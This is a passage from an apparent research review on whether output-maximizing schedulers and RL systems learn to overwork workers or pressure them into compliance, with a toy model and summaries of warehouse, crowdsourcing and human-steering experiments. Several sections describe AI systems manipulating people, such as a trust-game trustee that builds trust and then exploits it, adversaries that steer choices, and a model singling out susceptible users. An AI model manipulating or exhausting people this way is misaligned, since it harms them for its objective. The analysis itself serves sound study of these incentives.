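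In this model, a high replacement cost protects the worker because the optimizer can set a normal pace. A firm may not have that option when workers choose their own effort in response to pay. *Incentives, Burnout, and Turnover* (Dubra, Waiser and Benoit, 2025) models two periods in which effort in the first makes effort in the second harder. It shows that a firm may offer incentives strong enough to make workers exhaust themselves and leave, even when turnover is very costly and everyone understands the consequences. London Business School's *Why do performance incentives so often lead to burnout?* gives the example of a salesperson who works relentlessly and burns out on a 30% commission but stops trying on 20%, with no rate in between that produces steady effort. Dubra and colleagues find that committing to both periods' contracts in advance can limit turnover but reduces flexibility.

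### Charging the optimizer for injuries

If the firm subtracts h units for injury in every fast week, fast pace with weekly replacement yields 130 − c − h. Normal pace again yields more when h exceeds 30 − c, so if each replacement takes 10 units, h must exceed 20.

The charge also affects an optimizer with a short horizon, because it applies in the same week as the fast pace. A charge above 30 keeps the one-week planner at normal pace from the start and removes the long-horizon planner's final sprint. But a charge of 20, without replacement, has a perverse effect on the one-week planner. It still chooses the fast pace for a fresh worker, which nets 110 units against 100 at normal pace. From the second week on, it keeps the worn worker at normal pace, which yields 80 units against a net 70 at the fast pace. Output is then below the original 90, and the worker never recovers.

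These results assume that nobody is injured at the normal pace, which may not match real injury rates. They also depend on how much the firm pays for the harm, which may be much less than the harm itself. If the firm pays for only a quarter of the harm and replacing a worker costs 10 units, an optimizer will keep choosing the fast pace unless the harm exceeds 80 units a week.

### Choosing among exhausted workers

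An optimizer with several workers can also decide who gets the work. *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (Sariisik, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for this choice. The workers in its model are abstract nodes that could equally be machines, each with a low, moderate or high level of efficiency. An idle worker moves up a level at rate λ and down at rate μ, where λ is at least as large as μ. Completing a task puts the worker in an exhausted state, where the rates are swapped and it moves up at rate μ and down at rate λ.

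The assigning system has a limited budget for checking workers' states. In the first version, it gives a worker a task only if a check finds that worker highly efficient, and it divides its checks to maximize the long-run rate of completed tasks. With r = μ/λ, an idle worker is highly efficient for this share of the time:

1/(1 + r + r²)

The optimal policy gives no tasks to workers whose share is below a cut-off, and the cut-off rises as checks become scarcer. The share is 57% for a worker with r = ½ and 33% for one with r = 1, so the worker with r = 1 is the first to lose all work.

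The policy drops workers who are seldom at their best when it checks them, even if they recover quickly from a task. Sariisik and colleagues suggest that it drops such workers because they may take longer to recover, but the paper's transition rates imply otherwise. After a task, the average time to return to high efficiency is (λ + 2μ)/μ², which gets shorter as μ rises or λ falls, and the same changes push a worker below the cut-off.

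The numerical example is also doubtful. The paper reports 1.74 completed tasks per unit of time for ten identical workers, and 1.30 when recovery rates vary around the same average, with no checks for the slowest workers. The paper's formula reproduces the first figure, but at the stated rates it gives about 1.72 for the second, with all ten workers still employed. The formula would exclude workers only if the checking budget fell from 10 to about 0.7.

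In a second version, the system may also give tasks to moderately efficient workers, who sometimes fail. In an example with two workers, the best policy waits for full recovery only if the chance of success is below 0.15 for one worker and 0.23 for the other. Above those values, it assigns a task whenever the worker is partly recovered, even if most of those tasks fail.

The paper has no equivalent of the worked model's normal pace. Every task exhausts the worker who does it, so the system can only decide how often to use each worker. Dropping a worker resembles replacing them at no cost, since a colleague takes over the tasks. If pay depended on tasks, the dropped worker would be rested but have no income. Neither model includes a point at which fatigue becomes burnout, but *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (2026) uses a continuous fatigue level with a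 hard burnout threshold.

### Pressure to accept assignments

Now suppose the worker in the original model can refuse assignments and accepts 70% of them. The optimizer can apply pressure, for example by following each refusal with a worse shift. This costs 20 units in the first week, through disputes and lost time. Afterwards the worker accepts 90%, which is worth 20 extra units a week. Over T weeks the net gain is

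20(T − 1) − 20 = 20(T − 2)

A one-week planner would lose 20 units by applying pressure, so it never does. A two-week planner would break even, and a planner with any longer horizon would gain. Over 13 weeks, pressure adds 220 units, more than the 120 units that the planner gained by sparing the worker when its horizon was lengthened.

The two effects of the horizon are easiest to compare without an end date. This comparison uses a discount factor γ and leaves out replacement and injury charges. Relative to normal pace, fast pace gains 30 units at once and then loses 10 a week, so normal pace produces more when γ is above 0.75. Pressure loses 20 units at once and then gains 20 a week, so it produces a net gain when γ is above 0.5.

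| Discount factor | Pace for a fresh worker | Pressure to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Fast | No |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | Fast | Yes |
| Above 0.75 | Normal | Yes |

A longer horizon protects the worker from exhaustion but gives the optimizer a reason to make the worker more compliant, and with these numbers no discount factor avoids both problems. Some discount factors would avoid both if pressuring the worker lost the optimizer more than 60 units in the first week, because it would then take longer to gain from pressure than from sparing the worker. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar case outside work, in which YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

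To remove the incentive to apply pressure, a firm could train its scheduler with the one-step horizon that Farquhar and colleagues use in MONA. The scheduler would then return to the fast pace unless the overseer's approval score included a penalty of more than 30 units for giving a fresh worker a fast week.

The value of compliance is an assumption, although a general result supports it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) model a person who follows recommendations with some fixed frequency and otherwise keeps to an existing practice. They prove that the best achievable return never falls as that frequency rises, because a system with more compliant users can recommend the old practice part of the time and get the same result as before. They infer that trying to raise compliance is always beneficial. However, the theorem doesn't account for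 any downsides of raising it, and the benefit is to the system's objective. The result also requires the system to adjust its recommendations as compliance changes. If they stay the same, partial compliance can produce worse results than none.

Some refusals also correct the software's mistakes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where packers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended because the software didn't account for items that can fold. More compliance isn't always better, even for the optimizer. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot that planned around its human partner's trust built that trust by handling low-risk objects first. But it sometimes failed on purpose, because maximum trust didn't always give the best team performance.

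The assumption that pressure works permanently matters more. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients whose willingness to follow treatment recommendations can fall when the recommendations are burdensome. Suppose pressure on the worker raises acceptance to 90% for four weeks, after which resentment lowers it to 60% and loses 10 units a week. The net gain is 60 units after five weeks and zero after eleven. An optimizer with no end date and a long enough horizon would therefore not apply the pressure. One with a fixed end date would start the pressure five weeks before the end, because the later losses would fall under the next plan.

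Making workers more compliant can also benefit them, if the instruction is to rest. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that advises construction workers to take breaks. A worker's trust determines the probability that they follow the advice, and the objective counts both lost health and working time lost to breaks. For many types of worker, a planner that looked two steps ahead gave no advice at all. In some of these cases, greater trust would have led to more breaks, and the lost working time outweighed the health benefit over those two steps. A policy trained by reinforcement learning over 30 steps advised most of these workers early and often. For one type, trust and health were at first worse under this policy than under the two-step planner, but later both were better.

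## Simulated warehouses and platforms with tired workers

The worked model had one job, two speeds and invented numbers. Simulation studies use bigger models, with dozens of workers and thousands of tasks, and train software inside them to see what it learns. Such a study can show an optimizer changing its workers for gain only if assignments alter the simulated workers, the alteration affects later output, and the software plans far enough ahead to profit from it. The reward should also count output alone, because software that is rewarded for keeping workers rested gives little indication of how it would treat them without that reward.

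Krnjaic and colleagues built their warehouse software as an alternative to the industry's usual heuristics, which take a lot of engineering to adapt to each warehouse. In their simulation, they reward the software only for output, but pickers can't tire, so it can raise the pick rate only through better coordination, such as shorter walks. The researchers leave employees' welfare to future work. Other studies model more than the worker's location, usually adding stress, workload or fatigue and rewarding the software for limiting it.

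### Stress and trust in the reward

*A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Wu, Hu and Lin, 2017) models an assembly job that a person shares with a robot. A planner decides which of them does each step. Its state combines the stage of the job, whether the robot works or has broken down, and three levels each for the person's fatigue and trust in the robot, giving 54 states. Each step the person does has a 50% to 60% chance of raising fatigue by one level, and each step the robot does has a similar chance of lowering it.

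Wu and colleagues wrote the levels of fatigue and trust they wanted into the cost that the planner minimizes. A robot step costs 0.3 when trust is low and 0.03 when it is high. Giving a step to a person at the highest level of fatigue costs 0.3, but so does leaving a fresh person idle, and the cost is lowest at a level of fatigue in between. Wu and colleagues state that task assignment can regulate human trust and fatigue. The planner is therefore designed to change workers' trust and fatigue, and it would do so even if neither affected the speed of assembly.

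Wu and colleagues also tested whether software could learn how people respond without being given the probabilities in advance. It could, but it needed 812,872 simulated assembly cycles. At one cycle a minute, a single worker would take about 1,700 eight-hour shifts to produce that much data, while a thousand similar workers would produce it within two days. The method also assumed that the software could observe fatigue and trust perfectly at every moment.

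In *Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking*, Niu, Schulte and Negenborn (2020) trained robots to assign orders to people at picking stations, with a reward that counted human discomfort as well as performance. Of the four assignment policies they compared, only the learned one took discomfort into account effectively. They acknowledged that the learned policy might need refining to get close to the best trade-off.

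In a second paper with the same main title, Niu and Schulte (2021) simulated robots that learned about stress from sensor data and could assign short breaks as well as orders, depending on how stressed or recovered each worker was. Workers spent up to 50% less time under stress than with the benchmark policies, at comparable efficiency. If this result holds outside the simulation, the benchmark schedules caused a good deal of stress that added almost nothing to output, as one would expect if the harm were only a side effect. But the robots were rewarded for lowering stress, so the result doesn't show whether they would have raised it to increase output. Testing that would require training the same robots on efficiency alone and measuring the workers' stress.

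### Fairer loads and a faster pace

Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking*, trained a policy on efficiency alone. They simulated supermarket warehouses in which robots drive to the goods and human pickers walk there to load the goods onto the robots. Whenever a picker is free, the software chooses where they go next. A box of crisps may weigh one kilogram and a pack of drinks ten or fifteen, so they defined a picker's workload as the total weight lifted. They defined unfairness as the standard deviation of that total across pickers.

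One of the software's two reward signals penalizes elapsed time, and the other rises when the standard deviation falls. Smit and colleagues trained policies on each signal alone and on various mixtures, then compared them with two simple rules. The first sends each picker to the nearest suitable location. The second is the method that their industrial partner, the warehouse-automation company Vanderlande, then used.

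| Policy | Small warehouse: time (seconds) | Small: spread of weight lifted (kg) | Large warehouse: time (seconds) | Large: spread of weight lifted (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on time only | 8,586 | 308 | 6,540 | 228 |
| Trained on a mixture | 9,164 | 66 | 8,463 | 72 |
| Trained on fairness only | 19,962 | 61 | 21,525 | 51 |
| Nearest location | 10,619 | 278 | 9,823 | 253 |
| Company's rule | 10,087 | 442 | 9,569 | 472 |

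In the small warehouse, the mixed policy took 6.7% longer than the time-only policy and reduced the spread by 79%. In the large warehouse, the mixed policy took 29% longer and reduced the spread by only 68%. Some of this slowdown probably comes from imperfect training. When Smit and colleagues moved the small warehouse's mixed policy unchanged into a medium-sized one, it took only 2% longer than the time-only policy trained there, with 77% less spread. None of the mixed policies trained in the medium warehouse did nearly as well.

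The time-only policy is an output-only optimizer, and it shared the weight more evenly than the company's rule in all three sizes of warehouse. This is not evidence of an incentive to treat pickers fairly, because lifting never slows anyone down in this simulation. Walking speed varies at random around 1.25 metres a second, and loading time depends on the product. How the weight was shared therefore had no effect of its own on the time the policy was optimizing, and the policy's inputs did not include anyone's workload.

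The fairness measure also leaves out how hard everyone works. In the large warehouse, 30 pickers share 7,500 picks, which works out at about 94 picks an hour each under the company's rule, 106 under the mixed policy and 138 under the time-only policy. The simulated pickers don't walk or load any faster, so the increase must come from less walking and waiting. Real pickers get a short rest while they wait for a robot, so a policy of this kind could cut into their rest and raise the weight they lift per hour by almost half, without any rule about pace. The standard deviation would not show this increase if everyone's load rose together. Smit and colleagues reported that their partner was already implementing the method.

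Later work has broadened the list of things to reward. Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, assign workers to machines that make car parts. Their objective favours workers' preferences, experience and physical resilience, and aims to share popular and unpopular tasks equally. Medical restrictions rule out some assignments. They compared a simple greedy rule, a tree search and RL, and found that their approach improved fairness and the match with preferences over the baselines. Car industry experts rated the system as effective over 16 test sessions, though they wanted more continuity in who works where. The system receives each worker's preferences and resilience as data, so the study concerns how well software can respond to differences between people, not whether it would try to change them.

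### FORGE: contractors who burn out

Chayan Banerjee's simulator FORGE, from *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (2026), comes closer to meeting the conditions for a real test. It simulates a platform with 100 contractors. At each step, a task arrives and an allocator picks one contractor to do it. The allocator's reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, and is 1 if it does and 0 if it fails.

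Each contractor has a fatigue level f between 0 and 1. After a step, the new level is

min(1, f + a × load) for the contractor who did the task

max(0, f − recovery) for everyone else

Here a is the availability, either 1 or 0.5, that the contractor declared before the allocator chose. Contractors declare 0.5 once their fatigue passes 75% of a burnout threshold. They then do the task just as well but gain half the usual fatigue. If their fatigue passes the full threshold, their chance of success drops to a tenth of normal.

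Suppose that a task adds 0.2 to fatigue, a step of rest removes 0.05 and the threshold is 0.75. A contractor who always works at full load and gets every task is burned out when the fifth one arrives. Declaring reduced availability delays burnout only until the sixth task, so it is weak protection against an allocator that keeps choosing the same person. A contractor can take one task in three indefinitely at half load, but only one in five at full load, so serving every task at full load without anyone's fatigue building up requires at least five contractors.

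Banerjee compared several allocators over 200 tasks, which represent about a working week. Two are greedy rules that choose the contractor with the best reputation or the lowest price. A third uses TOPSIS, a standard ranking method that combines skill match, reputation and cost. Three more are bandit algorithms, which learn from results while deliberately trying options with little data. Banerjee's own allocator uses a neural network to predict each contractor's chance of success, then adds a bonus for uncertainty and a TOPSIS score whose weight shrinks over time.

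| Allocator | Tasks given to burned-out contractors | Tasks given to contractors who had declared reduced availability | Average chance of success, tasks 150–200 | Contractors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reputation | 22.8 | 36% | 0.441 | 11.8 |
| Lowest price | 6.2 | 9% | 0.463 | 13.8 |
| TOPSIS | 28.8 | 38% | 0.538 | 5.8 |
| LinUCB (bandit) | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.518 | 99.6 |
| Sliding-window UCB (bandit) | 0 | 0% | 0.455 | 62.4 |
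| Thompson sampling (bandit) | 0 | 0% | 0.449 | 96.6 |
| Banerjee's allocator | 25.8 | 37% | 0.555 | 7.6 |
| The same with fatigue switched off | 0 | 0% | 0.635 | 5.6 |

The table does not support Banerjee's description of the new allocator as a sustainable one that learns to steer work away from tiring contractors. The allocator sent 13% of tasks to people who were already burned out, slightly more than the reputation rule did. It chose contractors who had asked for lighter work about as often as the reputation rule and TOPSIS, neither of which accounts for fatigue. Its success rate was the highest of any method that had to deal with fatigue, but its lead over TOPSIS was small compared with the variation between the five runs.

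The way Banerjee trained the allocator probably explains this. The allocator's inputs include fatigue and declared availability, so it could in principle learn to avoid tired people. But every example in its preliminary training had fatigue set to zero, so it could learn about burnout only from failures on the live platform, where it had only 200 tasks.

LinUCB almost eliminated burnout, and its success rate in the last 50 tasks was only about 7% lower. The gap was larger early on, while it was still learning: over the first 100 tasks it averaged 0.442 against 0.577. Banerjee's main objection is that LinUCB used practically the whole pool, which would be impractical on a real platform because bringing contractors back takes money and effort. That may be true, but the reward does not account for either. The lowest-price rule kept burnout fairly low with only 14 contractors, because a contractor's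 price in FORGE rises with recent demand. The rule therefore keeps switching to someone else, much as a charge for fast weeks changed the planner's choices in the worked model.

### Burnout that lowers the score

FORGE includes tired workers, an effect of fatigue on output and an output-only reward, but its burnout counts mostly measure the allocator's mistakes rather than what optimization does to people. A contractor who would normally succeed 65% of the time succeeds 6.5% of the time when burned out. Thompson sampling, which spreads tasks over almost everybody, still averages a 45% success rate. An allocator that wants successful tasks should therefore nearly always prefer a rested contractor of ordinary skill to a burned-out expert.

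The size of the loss fits this reading. Sending 13% of tasks to contractors working at a tenth of their normal success rate would lower the average by roughly 0.07, and the gap between Banerjee's allocator and the version with fatigue switched off is 0.08. Burnout in FORGE is therefore a harmful side effect that lowers the score of the software causing it, so a better optimizer would cause less burnout.

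A better optimizer might still overwork people. Fatigue carries no penalty in FORGE until it crosses the threshold, so software that planned ahead would have an incentive to work the most skilled contractors up to that point. Burnouts would fall to almost zero, but those contractors would always be tired. We can't tell from Banerjee's allocator whether this would happen, because it scores each choice by expected success on the current task and doesn't plan for later ones.

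In one of two further experiments, each task tired contractors twice as fast. Banerjee's allocator sent 84 of the 200 tasks to burned-out people, and its average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.39. TOPSIS sent them 97 tasks, and a version of the allocator without the preliminary training sent them 76. Banerjee attributes the difference between the two versions to the trained one's tendency to keep choosing the same few contractors.

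The other experiment replaced half of the contractors. Banerjee measured performance as regret, the total shortfall in expected success compared with always having the best contractor available and fully rested. The replacement reduced the regret of Banerjee's allocator from 56.4 to 48.2, because the newcomers arrived rested. The platform paid nothing for them, as with cheap replacement in the worked model, but the allocator could not exploit this because it could not make anyone leave.

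FORGE is of little use for studying compliance, because its contractors never refuse a task and follow a fixed rule when they declare reduced availability. Contractors on half load do equally good work, so the platform loses nothing when they ask for it, and an allocator has no incentive to discourage them. On a real platform, lighter loads would usually mean less output or longer waits, so pressuring workers not to ask for them could be profitable.

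### Human stations in an Amazon simulation

Amazon stores goods in containers called totes. Half-empty totes waste space, so people and robots at workstations move items from one tote to another until some are empty. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose which totes go to which stations, using a simulator calibrated with real operational data. The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon, presented the paper at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

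The model does not include workers' fatigue, individual speed or willingness to follow instructions. The software receives 12 numbers, which describe the tote in question, the mix of totes on the floor, the rate at which totes become empty, and the queues at human and robot stations. The model distinguishes people from robots by the items they can handle, since people can safely move any item and robots can move only some.

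The main reward is the number of totes emptied per hour. Sengupta and colleagues add four limits, including queue limits of 150 at human stations and 750 at robot stations. During training, one part of the method learns the best policy under the current penalties, and another raises the penalty for any limit that the policy breaks.

They also trained a policy with no limits. It emptied 61.8 totes an hour, three times the 20.5 of their constrained policy, and exceeded the limit at human stations by 563. If the reported margins use the same units as the limits, about 713 totes were waiting at human stations and about six at robot stations. Under the constrained policy, the figures would be about 67 and 492. When trained only to maximize output, the software let work pile up at human stations, presumably because people can handle everything.

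This simulation gives the most direct evidence of the group that an optimizer pursuing only output will load people far beyond a limit its designers consider reasonable. But it isn't direct evidence about tired workers, because a long queue at a station doesn't necessarily make anyone work faster, and the simulated people don't slow down or quit because of it. The limit also has an operational purpose, since moving items between totes uses human capacity that other work needs. The threefold difference in output can't be attributed to that limit alone, because the unconstrained policy also broke a limit on the balance between totes to be emptied and totes to be filled.

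The method's theoretical guarantee covers only an average over many policies, so one policy could overload the human stations as long as another left them nearly idle. In practice, Sengupta and colleagues found individual policies that met every limit in all 20 repetitions of the training.

### The missing test

None of these studies trains a forward-looking system on output alone, with workers whose condition it can change and whose later output depends on that condition. Smit's time-only policy looked ahead, but its pickers never slowed down. FORGE's contractors did slow down, but the allocator chose one task at a time. The objectives of Niu's robots, Wu's planner, and the break-advice system that Mollabagher and colleagues simulated for construction workers all included the worker's condition. The theory's main prediction about learning systems, that they will alter workers' fatigue or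 compliance when doing so increases their reward, therefore remains largely untested in simulated workplaces.

The test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could replace FORGE's allocator with one that plans ahead, train it with several planning horizons, and compare the contractors' fatigue with their fatigue in the same software when fatigue has no effect on success. The researcher could extend the test to compliance by adding contractors who can refuse tasks and who remember how the platform treated them after their last refusal.

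Even a clear result would depend on the researchers' equation for fatigue, because a learning system adapts to that equation. If workers' success collapses at a certain level of fatigue, the software can do better by keeping them just below it, whereas a gradual slowdown favors letting them rest sooner. The equations in these studies are simple, and an experiment at an online grocer suggests that more elaborate ones can also be wrong.

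Vermin, Abbink and Schulte (2023), in *Bi-Objective Job-Shop Scheduling Considering Human Fatigue in Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, built a scheduler that weighs productivity against workers' fatigue. In 53% of simulated cases, it could improve the distribution of fatigue by a percentage more than four times the percentage of productivity lost. In a real picking operation, the model's predictions of workers' energy use differed from heart-rate measurements by an average of 2.2 kilocalories a minute and correlated with them only weakly. The researchers judged the fatigue model "unfit for application", and the schedules that took fatigue into account did not clearly reduce either measured fatigue or how tired workers felt. They suggest that the scheduler could use heart-rate measurements instead of the model's predictions.

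## Experiments on steering people and on whether they follow instructions

The fatigue model that failed at the online grocer used equations that researchers chose in advance. Software can also learn how people respond by training on records of their behavior. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a steering system this way and tested it on people.

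The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, which retains information about earlier events, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then used RL to train a second program, the adversary, to control the model's next input. The adversary received a reward when the model behaved as the researchers wanted. Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow and needed far too many trials, so the researchers used it with real players only after it was trained. They recruited these players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

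### Three games against a trained adversary

In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It earned a reward whenever the person picked a particular target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. The researchers trained the model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who picked the target 70% of the time. That figure is compared with the 50% one might expect if both squares paid equally often, not with a control group.

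The adversary produced this effect through timing. In simulations, it paid out on the target early, until the player had settled on it, and then assigned the other square's payments to rounds when the player was unlikely to pick that square. A dispatch system required to divide good trips equally between two districts could steer drivers the same way, by releasing one district's good trips when few drivers were there to take them, and an auditor who only counted trips would not detect it.

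The adversary also needed a good model of people. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning and ran it against their model of human players, it got that model to choose the target only 58% of the time. A scheduler trained on badly simulated workers would probably also lose much of its influence when directing real ones.

In the second game, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary was rewarded for players' errors. It could change only the order of the shapes, so this game comes closest to scheduling. It received no information about the individual player. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than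 the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any part of them to a software trustee. The amount passed was tripled, and the trustee then decided how much to return. One version of the trustee, trained to maximize its own earnings, returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 players, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to keep the two sides' total earnings equal, played with 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others.

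The trustee that maximized its earnings is the most important case for the theory of incentives. In the first two games, the researchers rewarded the steering itself, so the results show that software can steer people but not that an ordinary optimizer would learn to. The trustee's reward was money, and it learned to build trust because trust raised later investments. It therefore acted on an instrumental control incentive with real people. Like the planner in the worked model, it gave up some reward early to make people more cooperative and stopped treating them well at the fixed end date.

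People vary in how easily they can be steered this way. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, used much smaller networks to examine what an adversary changes in games like the first two. In the choice game, the adversary changed how people's preferences settled after unrewarded choices but had no significant effect on how they responded to rewards. A person's earlier behaviour predicted how far the adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted had started out almost indifferent between the options. A firm with a log for each worker might therefore estimate in advance whom a scheduler could steer most easily. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to single out susceptible users without anyone programming it to.

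The same two-step method can help people. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers about whether a person or an AI had written a text. A language model gave the volunteers hints about what to look for, but they were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict the judgments, then used RL to train a language model to write hints that the first model predicted would lead readers to the right answer. In a randomized experiment, readers with the new hints were right 63.8% of the time, more than eight percentage points better than readers with hints from a model trained on what people said they preferred.

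The model of readers was fairly crude. When it compared two hints for the same text, it identified the more helpful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In this task, at least, software could change people's decisions without an accurate model of them.

### Learning influence from recorded games

A firm may not want an untested system to experiment on its staff, but it usually has logs of their past work. Offline RL trains a policy on fixed logs like these, without running experiments during training. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested whether such logs are enough for a policy to learn how to influence a partner.

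The researchers used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soups together. For the first experiment, they recorded 20 games between people under the ordinary rules, and five more in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring. In one version, a soup counted double if the software's human partner delivered it. They recalculated the rewards in the old recordings to match the new scoring and trained the software on those recordings alone.

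Ten people then played with the software. It learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the partner responded by dropping an onion, picking up the plate and serving the soup. No player in the recordings had used this tactic, but some had put plates down after picking them up by mistake, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. Training combined the two behaviors. The software scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players, and higher than one trained by playing against copies of itself.

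In the second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes counted double, and the software also estimated its partner's current strategy. It blocked the way to the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work. When Hong and colleagues paired it with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced, it did no better than the other methods, so its advantage with people came from changing what they did. As with the trustee, nobody had rewarded the software for influence. It earned points for soups, and influencing its partner earned it more.

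This is an early demonstration, with ten players and a simple cooperative game. A supervisor could have achieved much of this effect by telling the partner that tomatoes were worth more. The software could not explain this, so it made one choice easier or another harder. A scheduler that issues assignments without giving reasons can influence workers in similar ways.

### When people work out the system

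In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) used a simulated road to test how long such influence lasts. They programmed an autonomous car to slow down human drivers while avoiding collisions. The car planned its moves as if drivers would always respond to the same move in the same way.

At first, drivers often yielded. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants increasingly chose to pass the car, and ten people driving with a steering wheel and pedals learned to avoid being slowed. These ten had already practised until they consistently reached expert scores, so improved driving skill probably does not explain the change in their behaviour.

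The researchers then built a controller that also estimated how the car's moves would change drivers' later behaviour. They tested it with 20 people, who met each version of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. At the end, the new controller was still slowing drivers or crossing ahead of them. The older method had lost most of its influence by then, and adding random noise to its moves did not prevent this. Drivers found the new controller harder to predict and felt that they had to change their driving more.

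In a related test, a drone repeatedly crossed the paths of 11 people. It had to back away less when its objective included keeping them uncertain about its goal. If this carries over to work, workers who understand a scheduler's rules have some protection against the scheduler, and an optimizer that plans far enough ahead may gain from being hard to understand. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where the people's actions reveal what they want.

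### Tips in a virtual kitchen

In most of these games, the software influenced people without giving them instructions. Workplace software usually gives explicit instructions, which people can ignore. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) studied whether people follow explicit advice and whether it helps them.

Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, managed a virtual kitchen. They assigned chopping, cooking and plating to three virtual workers with different skills and tried to complete four burgers as quickly as possible. The researchers used RL to train a policy for the game and estimate the long-term value of each move. They then used recordings of earlier players to find the simple rule that would have improved those players' moves the most. The rule was a single line of advice, such as "chef should never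 plate".

The main experiment compared this RL tip with no tip and with two alternatives. One was the tip that earlier players recommended most often. The other came from a simpler algorithm that identified frequent differences between people's moves and the best policy but did not account for how much each move mattered. In the ordinary version of the game, which had 1,317 participants, those with the RL tip averaged 22.5 steps in the last round, where the best possible result was 20. Among them, 35% played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

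A harder version, with 1,011 participants, removed the chef after two rounds. Players with the RL tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, and the best possible result was 34. Of these players, 19% played perfectly, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group.

In the harder version, the RL tip was to have the server cook twice. Players had just learned that the server was a poor cook, and few followed the tip at first, but compliance more than doubled over four rounds. More people followed the tip from earlier players, which was to have the server cook once. That seemed more natural but was wrong. Players with the RL tip also combined it with their own experience and discovered parts of the best strategy that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop once.

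The simpler algorithm's tip was to have the sous-chef plate twice. This was also part of the best strategy, yet players who received the tip did worse than those who received none. A correct instruction can lower performance when people don't know how to fit it into the rest of their work.

Bastani and colleagues tested ways to increase compliance with the RL tip in a further experiment with 1,496 players of the harder version. Some players received a payment for following the tip, some read that high-performing peers had followed it, and some got both. These incentives stopped after two rounds. The table shows the results two rounds later, in the final round, relative to players who received only the tip.

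| Incentive | Increase in compliance | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 18% | 0.4 |
| Payment and message about peers | 13% | 0.01 |
| Message about peers | 8% | −0.2 |

Only the payment produced a statistically significant saving, about 1% of a round. In the worked model, pressure that raised acceptance from 70% to 90% was worth a fifth of normal output. That figure may be reasonable for shift offers, because a firm usually loses more from a refused shift than from an ignored tip. But a system that only gives advice may have little to gain from pressure. The worked model's other assumption, that compliance lasts after the pressure ends, held here for the two rounds the researchers could observe.

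These players managed virtual workers, so they were more like managers who override Amazon's staffing software than like pickers.

### Changing the instructions to suit the worker

When people don't comply, the firm can also change the instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a field experiment at Alibaba's warehouses. Packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes, as with items that fold, they had information that the software lacked. At other times, the prescribed packing was too difficult or awkward, and they switched to a larger box.

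The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and new software adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the model flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Compliance rose because the software responded to the packers' behaviour, so it did not need to make them more obedient. A manager who looked only at the compliance rate could not tell whether the software had done this or had successfully pressured the packers. The experiment also shows that predicting when workers will disobey can have a benign use, although a firm could use the same predictions to decide whom to pressure.

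### Short tasks and months of work

Apart from Alibaba's packers, the people in these experiments were volunteers doing short tasks, most with little at stake. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus small bonuses in two of the games. Players in the virtual kitchen earned 25 to 85 cents a round.

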